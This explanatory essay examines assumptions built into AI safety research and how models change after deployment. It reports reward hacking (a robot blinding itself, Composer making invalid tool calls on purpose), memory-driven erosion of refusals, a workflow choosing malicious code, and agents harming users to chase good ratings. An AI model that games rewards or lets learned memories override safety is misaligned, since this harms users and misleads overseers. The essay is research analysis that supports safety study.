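# Hidden assumptions in AI safety research: what the field takes for granted about how AI is built, and how well those assumptions hold

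## What a paradigm assumption is, and the 2018 list of them

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm that their developers did not intend. Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet, above all artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Researchers cannot experiment on future systems, so they study present ones, or mathematical models of them, and hope that the lessons carry over. A paradigm assumption is a feature of how developers currently build or use AI that a piece of safety research depends on to be relevant or to work. If later systems lack that feature, the research may not apply to them.

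*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates five research problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office. The robot may knock over a vase because the direct route is faster. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. It may throw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers because asking the owner every time is impractical. It may put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop. Habits that suit an office may also be dangerous on a factory floor.

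Amodei and colleagues discussed these problems only for systems that learn from examples that come with the right answers (supervised learning) and systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards (reinforcement learning, or RL). They granted that other paradigms exist and expected similar problems there, but also noted that some of their problems, such as gaming a reward, make sense only for RL. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) asked more generally how to create agents that behave as their users intend, but it also cast its answer in RL terms. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues) observed that the literature usually does this, tying a safety issue, such as whether people can interrupt a system, to one particular kind of agent.

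In 2018, after attending a safety workshop run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Jon Gauthier, a researcher in machine learning and natural language processing, wrote a blog post questioning this. The post listed nine features of current machine learning that might not last. Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, two safety researchers, rated the items at a conference the same year. Krakovna's *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* (2018) explains in plain terms how she and Leike read the vaguer ones.

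### The items on the list

The first assumption on the list is the train/test regime. Developers train the robot in a mock office, test it in new rooms, and ship it. After that, it still responds to what its camera picks up, but it no longer learns. Under continual learning, which Gauthier called "online" or "lifelong" learning, the robot would keep changing in each customer's building, and within months it would differ slightly from the robot that passed the test.

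RL and the discrete-time Markov decision process (MDP) share an entry. In RL, the robot acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure changes it so that it gets more reward. Krakovna uses the term broadly, for any set-up in which an agent interacts with an environment and gets some sort of reward signal. The MDP is the standard mathematical model of RL. It divides time into steps, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the robot's action. Predicting the effect of a swing of the mop therefore requires knowing where the robot, the vase and the spill are now, but not how they got there. A robot with a single forward-facing camera rarely has all the information it needs about the current state.

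Stationarity and IID data are assumptions about where experience comes from. Stationarity means that the environment, or the process producing the data, does not change over time. In an office, the tenants, furniture and kinds of spill would stay the same year after year. IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", which means that each example is drawn independently from the same unchanging distribution, like training photographs picked at random from one box. Real offices break both conditions. A party leaves crumbs in six rooms at once, so the messes are not independent. Staff who expect the robot at five stop clearing up after themselves, so the robot's own work changes the messes it has to clean. The resulting mismatch between the inputs in training or testing and those in actual use is called distribution shift.

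In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues examined methods by which a classifier asks a human about unclear cases. Many of these methods assume either IID test data or a very simple set of possible rules. The researchers judged both assumptions "far too strong" for general use. They gave the example of spammers, who break the IID assumption by rewriting their messages in response to the filter. So safety researchers had criticized at least one item on Gauthier's list two years before it appeared.

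Two entries concern actions. One is about the action space, which is the set of actions a system can take. It is discrete if someone could list the actions (ahead, left, right, mop, stop) and continuous if they vary smoothly, like the pressure on the mop. A chatbot that builds its answers by picking word fragments from a fixed vocabulary has a discrete action space, though a very large one. Gauthier's other entry was for RL agents whose actions have effects that the designer specified beforehand. Krakovna and Leike were unsure what this meant and settled on a fixed set of actions that the agent cannot add to. On that reading, the robot may combine "push" and "lift" in ways nobody foresaw, but it cannot gain a new kind of action, such as ordering bleach over the office network.

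The next two assumptions are that the model uses gradient-based learning and that it is parametric. Gradient-based learning makes small changes to a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that most reduces its error. If the robot scrubs at a shadow, the procedure calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error, then shifts them all slightly. Gauthier's example of an alternative was neuroevolution, which produces many varied copies of a network, keeps the ones that clean best, and varies those again, without calculating which changes would reduce the error. A parametric model holds its knowledge in a fixed number of parameters, so learning from ten thousand new rooms changes their values but not their number. A nonparametric robot could instead store every room it had cleaned and compare each new one with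 the closest matches, so its memory would grow with experience.

The eighth entry is the assumption that systems optimise discrete tasks or objectives. A specified objective is the goal, reward or written rule that developers give a system. It may differ from what they intend and from what the system learns to pursue. For example, developers who want a clean office might give a robot the objective "no visible dirt at six o'clock", and training may well produce a robot that sweeps dirt under the carpet.

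The last assumption on the list is probabilistic inference, which means representing uncertainty as probabilities and revising them in light of evidence. Gauthier himself marked it as heresy. The robot, for example, puts the chance that a crumpled object is rubbish at 95 per cent, then lowers it when its camera picks up handwriting. Krakovna could not say what the alternative would be, and it is not obvious what safety research would look like if this assumption failed.

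### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier sorted safety work into short-term, mid-term and long-term. Short-term work, which Gauthier preferred to call machine learning security, deals with problems in systems already in use, such as tampered training data, attackers who reconstruct that data, biased outputs, and models that nobody can interpret. Mid-term work covers future systems that are more powerful and more widely used. It includes supervising reward-based learning at scale, preventing side effects, and keeping systems under control in unfamiliar conditions. Most of the cleaning robot's problems belong in this category. Long-term work is theoretical and includes studying how a superintelligent system could keep human values while it redesigns itself.

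Gauthier questioned a common justification for mid-term safety research, which is that it will also help with the long-term dangers. In 2017, for example, Leike and others built small grid worlds to test the safety of RL agents, and said they had chosen the tests with very powerful agents in mind. This justification holds only if a solution developed now is still relevant when such agents arrive, and the way engineers build and use AI may change before then. Gauthier therefore asked safety researchers to make sure, for any assumption that might fail, that their questions still matter and their solutions still work whether or not it holds.

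This concern differs from the older complaint that superintelligence is too distant to bother with. The usual reply to that complaint is that hard problems need an early start, but starting early doesn't help if the research is about the wrong kind of AI.

The illustration came from urban transport. New York in the 1890s had over a hundred thousand horses, and their dung, urine and carcasses threatened public health. A planner could cut the number of horses, which would have choked a growing city, or find better ways to remove the waste. Gauthier admitted that the second option would have looked like the right one. Then motor vehicles and electric trolleys replaced the horses. In the analogy, a change of paradigm defeats earlier research in two ways:

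- The problem disappears. Cars leave no manure, and they bring exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which a planner of the horse era was in no position to foresee.
- The problem stays but the solution no longer fits. Runaway horses hurt pedestrians and so do cars, yet the measures that worked against a bolting horse look nothing like an airbag.

In AI, Gauthier suggested that reward specification, the problem of giving an RL system a reward that captures what people want, might matter only if the assumptions of RL and MDPs, stationarity and IID data, discrete actions, and pre-specified effects all continued to hold. That seems too strong, because a robot whose motors vary smoothly still needs a reward that matches its owner's wishes. At least the assumption of discrete actions seems unnecessary for the problem to matter.

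Removing manure was also more useful than the analogy suggests. New York's horses produced 2.5 million pounds of manure and 60,000 gallons of urine a day, according to *George Edwin Waring*, by the American Society of Civil Engineers. From 1895 Waring, the new sanitation commissioner, sent out uniformed crews who cleared a shin-deep layer across the city and sold the manure as fertiliser. Horses also remained in use for years afterwards. Milwaukee still had 12,500 of them in 1907, producing 133 tons of manure a day, according to the history magazine *American Heritage*. A remedy inside the old paradigm can evidently be useful for years. But removing manure could not make cars safe, which is the comparison Gauthier needed, since the disputed claim was about mid-term work helping with a later danger.

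Krakovna challenged the analogy, replying that people of the carriage era could have invented brakes, seat belts and stop lights. Leike replied that they could have imagined super-fast horses and built roads without pedestrians.

Gauthier expected most of the nine items to be obsolete within decades, and asked whether the engineers of earlier AI booms, who hand-coded expert knowledge as rules, would have predicted MDPs. In a footnote, Gauthier described this belief as only an intuition, based on experience in the field and reading the history of technology. Gauthier also conceded that the probability of a paradigm shift is hard to estimate, and that the most philosophical parts of safety research would survive one. The list is best read as a set of questions to investigate, and its forecast deserves little weight.

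### Kuhn's paradigms and Gauthier's

Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* made the word "paradigm" famous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used it both for everything a scientific community shares (theories, instruments, values) and, more narrowly, for model achievements that later researchers imitate, such as Newton's *Principia*. In normal periods, scientists solve puzzles that the paradigm supplies. When stubborn anomalies accumulate, scientists can lose confidence in the paradigm and a rival can replace it. Kuhn called theories from before and after such a revolution incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure, because the standards for a good solution change and so do the meanings of some words, such as "mass" between Newton and Einstein. Kuhn stressed that this did not rule out all comparison.

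Gauthier explicitly set this meaning aside and used "technological paradigm" to mean just the set of tools and procedures engineers use to pursue their targets. Paradigms in this sense can be compared without a theory of incommensurability, as a carriage can be compared with a car. The weaker meaning also makes the argument easier to check, because we can examine each item separately, such as whether systems still stop learning at deployment or still learn by gradients, and the other items can hold even if one fails.

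Economists of innovation have used a similar idea since the 1980s. Dosi and Yu (2018), in *Capabilities Accumulation and Development*, describe a technological paradigm, such as the internal combustion engine, as a body of practice, often a product design, combined with an understanding shared by professionals in a field. The paradigm also determines which problems engineers consider worth solving. Makers of thermionic valves, the glass tubes of early electronics, worried about heat loss. With solid-state components, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation far more. This is perhaps a better model for AI than the example of horses, since the old problem shrank without vanishing. Dosi and Yu add that clear-cut revolutions do not always occur, and that ordinary progress sometimes mixes with new sources of knowledge.

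### The opposing premise

Gauthier's main example of the reasoning he criticised was a November 2016 essay by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano argued that developers might build "prosaic" AGI, which would replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Such a system would most likely come from RL, and nobody had a ready method for training an RL system to pursue human values. He imagined an automated company, trained with RL to maximise profit, that might outcompete human firms at making widgets and also at manipulating people and influencing governments.

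Christiano put the chance that AGI would be prosaic at more than 10 per cent, and thought that was enough to make prosaic AGI the largest focus of alignment research. Learning algorithms with plenty of computing power had done surprisingly well against methods that relied on an understanding of thought. If AGI came soon, it was more likely to be prosaic, and early safety work would matter more. Even a different kind of AGI would probably reuse many of the same techniques.

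Christiano also gave an upper bound on how much researchers could lose by not knowing the details. Suppose the right safety method depends entirely on some unknown design choice, and the most likely option has probability *p*. Researchers who bet on that option will be right with probability *p*, so knowing the answer in advance would multiply the value of their work by at most 1/*p*. If *p* is one quarter, the factor is four. The calculation is sound, but it needs a list of options that includes a reasonably probable one. Prosaic AGI provides such a list by definition. Gauthier worried about a successor that nobody has thought to list, and the bound is little help in that case.

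Others had openly stated a related premise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose earlier work had not assumed any particular form of AGI, announced in May 2016 that half its team would study what follows if AGI comes from techniques like present-day machine learning. Jessica Taylor, who led the project, gave a talk on it that year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, which listed three assumptions: that future AI will probably look in many ways like a more powerful version of current machine learning, that AGI will probably arrive within a couple of decades, and that it is good to build AI that carries out limited tasks. The first is a form of paradigm continuation, the assumption that the main approach to building advanced AI stays the same over the period that matters. Taylor's version is weaker than Christiano's premise, since a descendant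 of today's methods could still contain new ideas about intelligence.

Taylor was not confident that all three assumptions were true, but considered them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. Taylor also argued that the machine learning aspects of AGI were worth studying even if AGI turned out unlike modern machine learning in most respects, because these aspects were easier to study now and later developments were unlikely to make them completely irrelevant.

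## How two researchers rated the assumptions

Krakovna and Leike discussed Gauthier's list in a session at EA Global London 2018, an effective altruism conference. They wanted to assess what they called the machine learning approach to safety, which selects problems that will probably arise in advanced AI and that researchers can already study in current systems. The alternative, the foundations approach, starts from superintelligence and reasons from first principles. The machine learning approach has the advantage of allowing experiments, but it is also the one Gauthier's worry applies to.

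Krakovna and Leike gave each assumption two scores from 1 to 10, one for reliance, meaning how much safety research would lose if the assumption failed, and one for how likely it is to hold in general AI systems. An assumption is a concern when reliance is high and likelihood is low, because research then depends on something that probably won't hold. In *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, Krakovna described the scores as quick intuitive judgements that she and Leike might well revise.

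### The results

Krakovna and Leike judged that safety research depends strongly on the assumption that AI will fit the reinforcement learning (RL) framework, and that this assumption is likely to hold. They said they would be very surprised if general AI did not fit the framework, which they defined broadly enough to include evolutionary methods.

The raters separated MDPs from RL and grouped MDPs with the train/test regime and stationarity, as simplifications that help with prototyping a safety method and "don't seem difficult to generalize from". On this view, a researcher can develop a method for a robot that stops learning when it ships and works in an office that never changes, then extend the method to messier cases. Krakovna gave no argument that the extension would be easy. This claim is also the easiest of theirs to check, because researchers can take a method that works under a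 simplification and test it without that simplification.

The assumption that actions are discrete was the only one on the list that the two researchers strongly relied on but did not strongly expect to hold. Krakovna was not sure this mattered much, because she expected engineers to find good ways to divide continuous actions into steps, such as treating the pressure on a mop as one of twenty levels.

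The two researchers worried little about the assumptions of gradient-based learning and parametric models. Much safety work is about designing good objectives, and a penalty for breaking vases is the same whether developers train a robot with gradients or neuroevolution. This argument holds for specifying an objective but is less convincing for getting a system to pursue it, since the goal a system ends up with may depend on how developers trained it. Some safety research also depends directly on architecture, because researchers who inspect a network's internal workings need to know what kind of network it is. Both raters worked on how to specify objectives, and they spent the second half of the session comparing approaches to that problem. When they wrote "we rely on", they were probably describing their own part of the field better than the rest.

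Krakovna and Leike disagreed about how far safety work relies on "discrete tasks or objectives", and Krakovna thought the wording was probably the cause. She had pictured an agent trained from scratch for one specific task, while Leike had pictured an agent with any objective, even one as general as maximising human approval. A chatbot trained to please people on every subject would fit the assumption as Leike read it, but not as Krakovna did.

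The audience added an assumption that Gauthier had missed, the agent/environment boundary, which treats an agent as separate from the world it acts on. Krakovna thought that safety work relies on it a lot and that it is moderately likely to hold, which makes it troublesome in the same way as the assumption of discrete actions. She did not suggest that a technical fix was on the way, so it may have been the most worrying assumption of the session.

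### Reasons to expect continuity

Krakovna set a high bar for a change comparable to the one from horses to cars, requiring that deep learning or RL become obsolete. Leike's super-fast horses illustrate a general method of taking existing technology, increasing one of its properties, and looking for what breaks. This should reveal the dangers that grow with that property, because a fast horse endangers pedestrians just as a fast car does. It would miss dangers that come from a different technology, such as exhaust fumes, which horses don't produce at any speed.

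The recipe also produces false alarms. Krakovna's example was the fear that high speeds would harm the human body, which proved unfounded. She thought preparing early was worth a few such mistakes.

Gauthier's *Conceptual issues in AI safety* (2018) also uses Krakovna's example of stop lights, but as a modern safety measure unlike those of the horse era. Stop lights don't require engines, so they support Krakovna's point better than Gauthier's. Airbags would be a better example for Gauthier.

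An audience member, Vishal, gave a more general argument for continuity. If there are many ways to build general AI, the ones with the most money and effort behind them are more likely to get there first, if they can get there at all. The argument has some force because it doesn't require the current approach to be the best one. A worse method may well succeed first if many more engineers are working on it.

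But the argument depends heavily on the proviso that current methods won't stop making progress, and anyone who expects a paradigm shift may think they will. The argument also supports a whole approach more than any particular assumption on the list. A laboratory with a large budget for deep learning can spend part of it on making its systems learn after deployment, and the investment would then cause the train/test assumption to fail. The argument also doesn't cover what comes after the first general AI, which might help to invent a different kind of system. It gives good support to RL and gradient-based learning in the near term, but rather little to the finer details. Google DeepMind made a similar assumption of continuity in its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Krakovna co-authored.

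### Problems with the scores

The ratings come from only two people, Leike and Krakovna, who both worked at DeepMind. Leike was a research scientist on its technical safety team, according to a podcast interview that year, 80,000 Hours' *#23* (2018). People who share an employer, a research topic and a set of tools tend to share blind spots, so the two researchers' agreement on most items is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

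Vaguely worded assumptions cause a subtler problem than the mix-up over objectives. A rater can score reliance with one version of an assumption in mind and likelihood with another. RL in the broad sense is very likely to last, because nearly any useful AI agent will act and get some kind of feedback. But safety results often depend on a narrower version of RL, to which that high likelihood doesn't apply. For example, Krakovna later told a commenter that one of her own posts assumed a standard RL setup and was not meant to apply to large language models, though some version of its result might hold for models with further training.

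The raters also set no date. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, which describes a method the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) insisted that planners fix a time horizon before judging which assumptions are vulnerable. Krakovna and Leike did tie their scores to an event, the arrival of general AI, but the likelihood that an assumption will hold still depends on when that happens. The assumptions of stationary data and discrete actions, for example, are more likely to hold for five years than for fifty. In its 2016 agenda, MIRI had at least named a period, the next 20 years.

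Finally, nobody can check the scores against outcomes afterwards, because a likelihood of 7 out of 10 may mean 70 per cent or just "fairly likely". Probabilities could be checked by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the assumption held and 0 if it failed. A forecast of 0.8 would then get a penalty of 0.04 if the assumption held and 0.64 if it failed, while a forecast of 0.5 would get 0.25 either way. Over many forecasts, this rule favours people who judge their own uncertainty accurately.

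A contributor to Shah (2018), *Alignment Newsletter #31*, praised the post for being concise but said that most of the views came without explanations. The contributor also urged other safety researchers to repeat the exercise, to reveal the sources of their disagreements.

In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team did a similar exercise, rating their agreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of arguments that AGI would end in ruin. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives the spread of their answers and their comments. Unlike the 2018 exercise, it used a single scale of agreement. People often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and many of these cases ended up as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". The team concluded that two separate scores would have been better, so the basic design of the 2018 exercise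 was sound, even if it was carried out hastily.

### Assumptions that fail together

Scoring each assumption separately doesn't show how they depend on one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method for keeping the cleaning robot safe works only if four assumptions all hold, and that each is 80 per cent likely. If they are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so the method is more likely to fail than work. If they always hold or fail together, the probability is 80 per cent. In the worst case, no two fail at once, so the four 20 per cent chances of failure add up to 80 per cent, and the probability that all four hold is only 20 per cent. The same four scores are therefore compatible with any probability from 20 to 80 per cent.

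Gauthier's paradigm shift is a reason to expect something in between. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a shift that breaks all four assumptions, and without a shift each holds independently with probability 8/9, then each assumption is still 80 per cent likely overall (0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8). The chance that all four hold is about 56 per cent (0.9 × (8/9)⁴ ≈ 0.56).

The effect is reversed for a field with several methods. Suppose researchers have four methods that each need just one of the assumptions, and only one method has to work.

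| How the four assumptions depend on one another | One method that needs all four works | At least one of four methods works, each needing one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.41 | 0.998 |
| 10% chance of a shift that breaks all four, otherwise independent | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Stand or fall together | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the assumptions tend to hold or fail together, a method that needs all of them is more likely to work than if they were independent, but a field that has spread its work across several methods is more likely to see them fail at once. Gauthier asked whether safety researchers should diversify across possible paradigm changes, and the answer depends on how closely the assumptions are linked. Four methods that would all fail in the same shift give much less protection than four that would fail in different ones.

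In 2022, one member of the DeepMind team agreed that narrow AI would not be enough to remove the danger, but only on the assumption that the world cannot cooperate to avoid building AGI. Readers cannot see most such links between answers in the published tables, because the team sorted each row from agreement to disagreement, so one person's answers cannot be followed from row to row.

### What a better rating would need

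A better exercise would start from particular pieces of research. Raters would state the narrowest version of the assumption that each result needs, then give a probability that it will hold by a certain date or for a certain kind of system. They would say what would count as failure, give their reasons, and estimate how the probability changes if another assumption fails. The panel would include people from several laboratories and from outside them, and each would answer before hearing the others. A more finely divided list would also help. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, for example, separated a system's internal characteristics from the effects of its surroundings on it and its effects on them.

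RAND's method shows how to use the answers. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book named after the RAND study, Dewar says the assumptions to worry about are those that are both "load-bearing" and "vulnerable". These terms correspond closely to high reliance and low likelihood. His example is a dinner for two, where the guest's availability is always load-bearing but is much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday.

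Once planners find such an assumption, they choose signposts, which are events that would show it failing. The 1993 study stressed that signposts must be unambiguous. For the train/test regime, a signpost might be the release of the first widely sold system whose parameters keep changing while customers use it. Planners also look for shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Laboratories could agree to retest any system that learns after release, which would be a shaping action if it made such systems less attractive to sell. As a hedging action, researchers could develop tests for systems that keep changing.

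Shaping actions matter more in AI than the 2018 scores imply. Developers choose much of how future AI is designed, and raters sometimes work for those developers, but rating an assumption by its likelihood treats that design as something to predict rather than influence.

Dewar's evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal. In 1987, planners using it found that a proposed military doctrine depended on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons, and the doctrine's writers changed it to address this. Dewar admitted that it is difficult to count the surprises the method has prevented. The EA Global session supports one of the book's claims, that outsiders who see a written list of assumptions will often notice that a crucial one is missing. The audience there noticed that the list left out the agent/environment boundary.

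### Assumptions about how to do the research

All of these ratings concern how developers build AI. Adam Shimi, writing for the AI safety company Conjecture in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), listed six assumptions about how researchers come to know things:

- Boundedness: the problem has limits that researchers can estimate. Cryptographers, for example, assume an attacker with limited computing power. Shimi saw no comparable limit on how strongly an AI might act on the world, short of the laws of physics.
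- Direct access: researchers can experiment on the thing itself. The systems Shimi worried about did not exist yet.
- Iteration: researchers can fail safely and try again, as the Apollo engineers did with rocket parts that kept breaking. A catastrophe may allow no second try.
- Relaxed ergodicity: averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later. A powerful optimiser can make improbable outcomes common.
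- Closedness: researchers can study the problem in isolation. Attackers sometimes steal a computer's secrets by measuring its power consumption, which most security models leave out.
- The "Newtonian" assumption: a system responds to a push in a simple, predictable way. A cancer may respond to a drug that blocks one signalling pathway by using another.

Two of these overlap with the 2018 discussion. Closedness is similar to the agent/environment boundary, and relaxed ergodicity resembles stationarity. The others can fail without any change of paradigm. For example, a laboratory could keep every feature on Gauthier's list and make the same kind of system stronger until one mistake was beyond repair. The iteration assumption would then fail, and even perfect likelihood scores for Gauthier's assumptions would not have predicted it.

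Shimi also argued that these failures contribute to one another. If nobody can bound the damage from a first failure, iteration is unsafe, so researchers cannot wait for the real system before studying it. Conjecture expected all six assumptions to fail by default, though Shimi asked readers only to examine them.

The reasons for expecting this depend heavily on one premise, that future AI will powerfully reshape the world and no one will be able to interrupt it. In 2022, DeepMind's team was less pessimistic on a related point. Several members mostly agreed that some problems would first appear naturally in dangerous settings, but one replied that researchers can create analogous examples beforehand, and another said they can still usefully study such problems in safe settings. If so, researchers can make progress without direct access to the real problem, as long as the artificial examples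 resemble it closely enough.

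## Training that ends before deployment

The train/test regime is first on Gauthier's list, and Krakovna and Leike counted it among the simplifications that safety methods could drop without much trouble. As of late 2026, enough AI products change after release that this view can be tested.

Safety work relies in several ways on training stopping before release. Developers' pre-release tests then describe the system that people will use. Safety training also lasts, so a chatbot that learned to refuse requests for malicious code continues to refuse them. A safety argument can refer to one fixed set of weights (a neural network's parameters), so the developer, an outside evaluator and a regulator all know they are discussing the same system. The cleaning robot's new office may still differ from the mock one, but only the robot's inputs change.

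The core of most AI systems is still trained before deployment and then left unchanged. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026 that large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, learn in big blocks of training before release, and that praising one in a chat does not change its weights. One obstacle to learning after release is catastrophic forgetting. A network spreads what it knows across all its weights, so training it on something new overwrites some of the old. In March 2026 the researchers Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik criticised current systems because all their learning happens offline, under human control, before deployment, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*.

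But in addition to its weights, a deployed agent has stored notes, tools and a procedure for combining its steps, and any of these can change while the weights stay the same.

### How a system changes after release

The shallowest change is to the text a model receives. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets agents on its Managed Agents platform keep notes as files that later sessions can read. In May 2026 it added a process it calls dreaming. This process reads the stored notes and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new set of notes without duplicates or outdated entries, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. Customers can let the changes take effect automatically or check them first. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* reported that memory was then in public beta and dreaming was a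 research preview.

Memory of this kind makes a large difference to performance. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) describes tests of it, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports some of the results in *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*. On a benchmark of questions about a database, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without. Mistakes in memory can also persist. In the same tests, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building while playing the video game *Pokémon Red* and got lost. The dreaming process compared the note with the original log and corrected it, but in runs that kept the wrong note, Claude went back and forth without reaching the next city.

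An agent can also write small programs, save them and use them again. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents built on eight LLMs 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked a harmless archive, then one that might contain a file path leading out of the folder to the system's password file. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time, either because the saved tool had a flaw or because they used a sound tool carelessly. This is not clearly a case of drift, since a model that writes insecure code would also do so when first deployed, but a saved tool can carry one mistake into all the later tasks that use it.

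Retraining on usage data changes the weights themselves. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model that predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases new versions of it throughout the day, while most developers release a named model every few months. In March 2026 the company said it does the same with Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they collect billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current version, turn users' reactions into rewards, adjust all the weights, test the new version, and release it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Composer therefore comes close to learning while customers use it, though each version stays fixed for a few hours.

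The cycle taught Composer some bad habits. The engineers had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making one on purpose when it would probably fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers fixed both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulation, so each trick soon shows up as a bug. That is plausible for broken code, but users are much less likely to complain that a model has become too willing to help them with something harmful.

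### A model that directs its own training

In the deepest kind of change, the model takes part in updating its own weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL and gave it short passages of text to absorb, so that it could answer questions about them later without seeing them. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", here a list of statements that follow from the passage.
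2. A standard training procedure fine-tunes the model on those statements, turning the old weights θ into new weights θ′. To save computing power, it trains only a small add-on to the network.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage from memory. The proportion it gets right is the reward.
4. For each of 50 passages, the procedure tries five self-edits, picks the one that helped most, and trains the model to write more like it. Then the cycle repeats.

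Training on the passages alone raised the share of questions the model answered correctly only from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent. Adding the statements it wrote before step 4 raised the score to 39.7 per cent, and after two rounds of step 4 the score reached 47.0 per cent. Statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent.

When Zweiger and colleagues fed the model a stream of passages and updated it after each one, it gradually got worse on the earlier passages, though it never collapsed. The method is also slow, because scoring a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. For safety, the more serious limitation is that the reward counts only correct answers about the passage, so nothing in the cycle would detect it if the model stopped refusing harmful requests.

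Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds, and attributes forgetting to limited capacity, since a full network has to give up old information to store new. Two Google researchers, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, followed this on 27 October 2026 with Google Research's *The sleep framework*. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, short-term parts. While asleep, it takes no input, moves that information into fresh parameters in slower parts, and then trains on examples it has generated itself. Google also calls this last stage dreaming, but unlike Anthropic's process, it changes the weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reported that a model that learned one unfamiliar language after another this way lost almost nothing of the earlier ones. The article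 treated the method as research that might later reach products.

The training doesn't have to use gradients. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a model with 27 billion parameters raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems by 6.6 points by editing its weights directly. Judging by public announcements, though, leading laboratories had not put self-directed weight updates into a product by December 2026. Anthropic instead offered customers memory, and Cursor offered frequent retraining.

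### What happens to safety behaviour

Shao and colleagues found clearer drift when they looked at memory. They gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary software problems and had it distil strategies from them. The agent was built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from Alibaba. When they put the strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code, it refused far less often, even though its weights had not changed.

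In another experiment, an automatic search ran for 20 rounds to find a better way to organise the steps of a coding system. The resulting design wrote three answers independently and then chose among them. This looked innocuous, but the choosing step favoured detailed answers, and in one case it selected an answer with working malicious communication over one that harmlessly simulated it.

For each experiment, Shao and colleagues also tried adding a safety reminder to the prompt as a simple fix. For example, they told the agent with memory to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently.

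| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the memory experiment, refusals fell by 45 points but successful attacks rose by only 20, so many of the requests that the agent stopped refusing still didn't lead to a successful attack. Before the change, the agent had no added text in its prompt, so some of the fall in refusals might come from having any long block of coding advice there, regardless of what the agent had learned. The cause hardly matters to a customer, because an agent that uses its memory will have such a block in its prompt.

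Agents can also learn bad shortcuts from memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each recording which past actions had earned good feedback, and then gave the agents a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the kind of action that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent offered reassurance and deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. None of the seven models tested made this kind of mistake without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the results show how readily models pick up a bad lesson, but give little evidence of how often they would learn one in real use.

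The timing of the drift varied. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent behaved stably until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Retraining produced a slower decline. Two models with seven billion parameters trained for 200 steps on coding problems they had set themselves, and their safety scores declined gradually throughout. Shao and colleagues noted that such declines occur even when the training data contain nothing openly harmful. An extra round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its starting level. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may hold up better.

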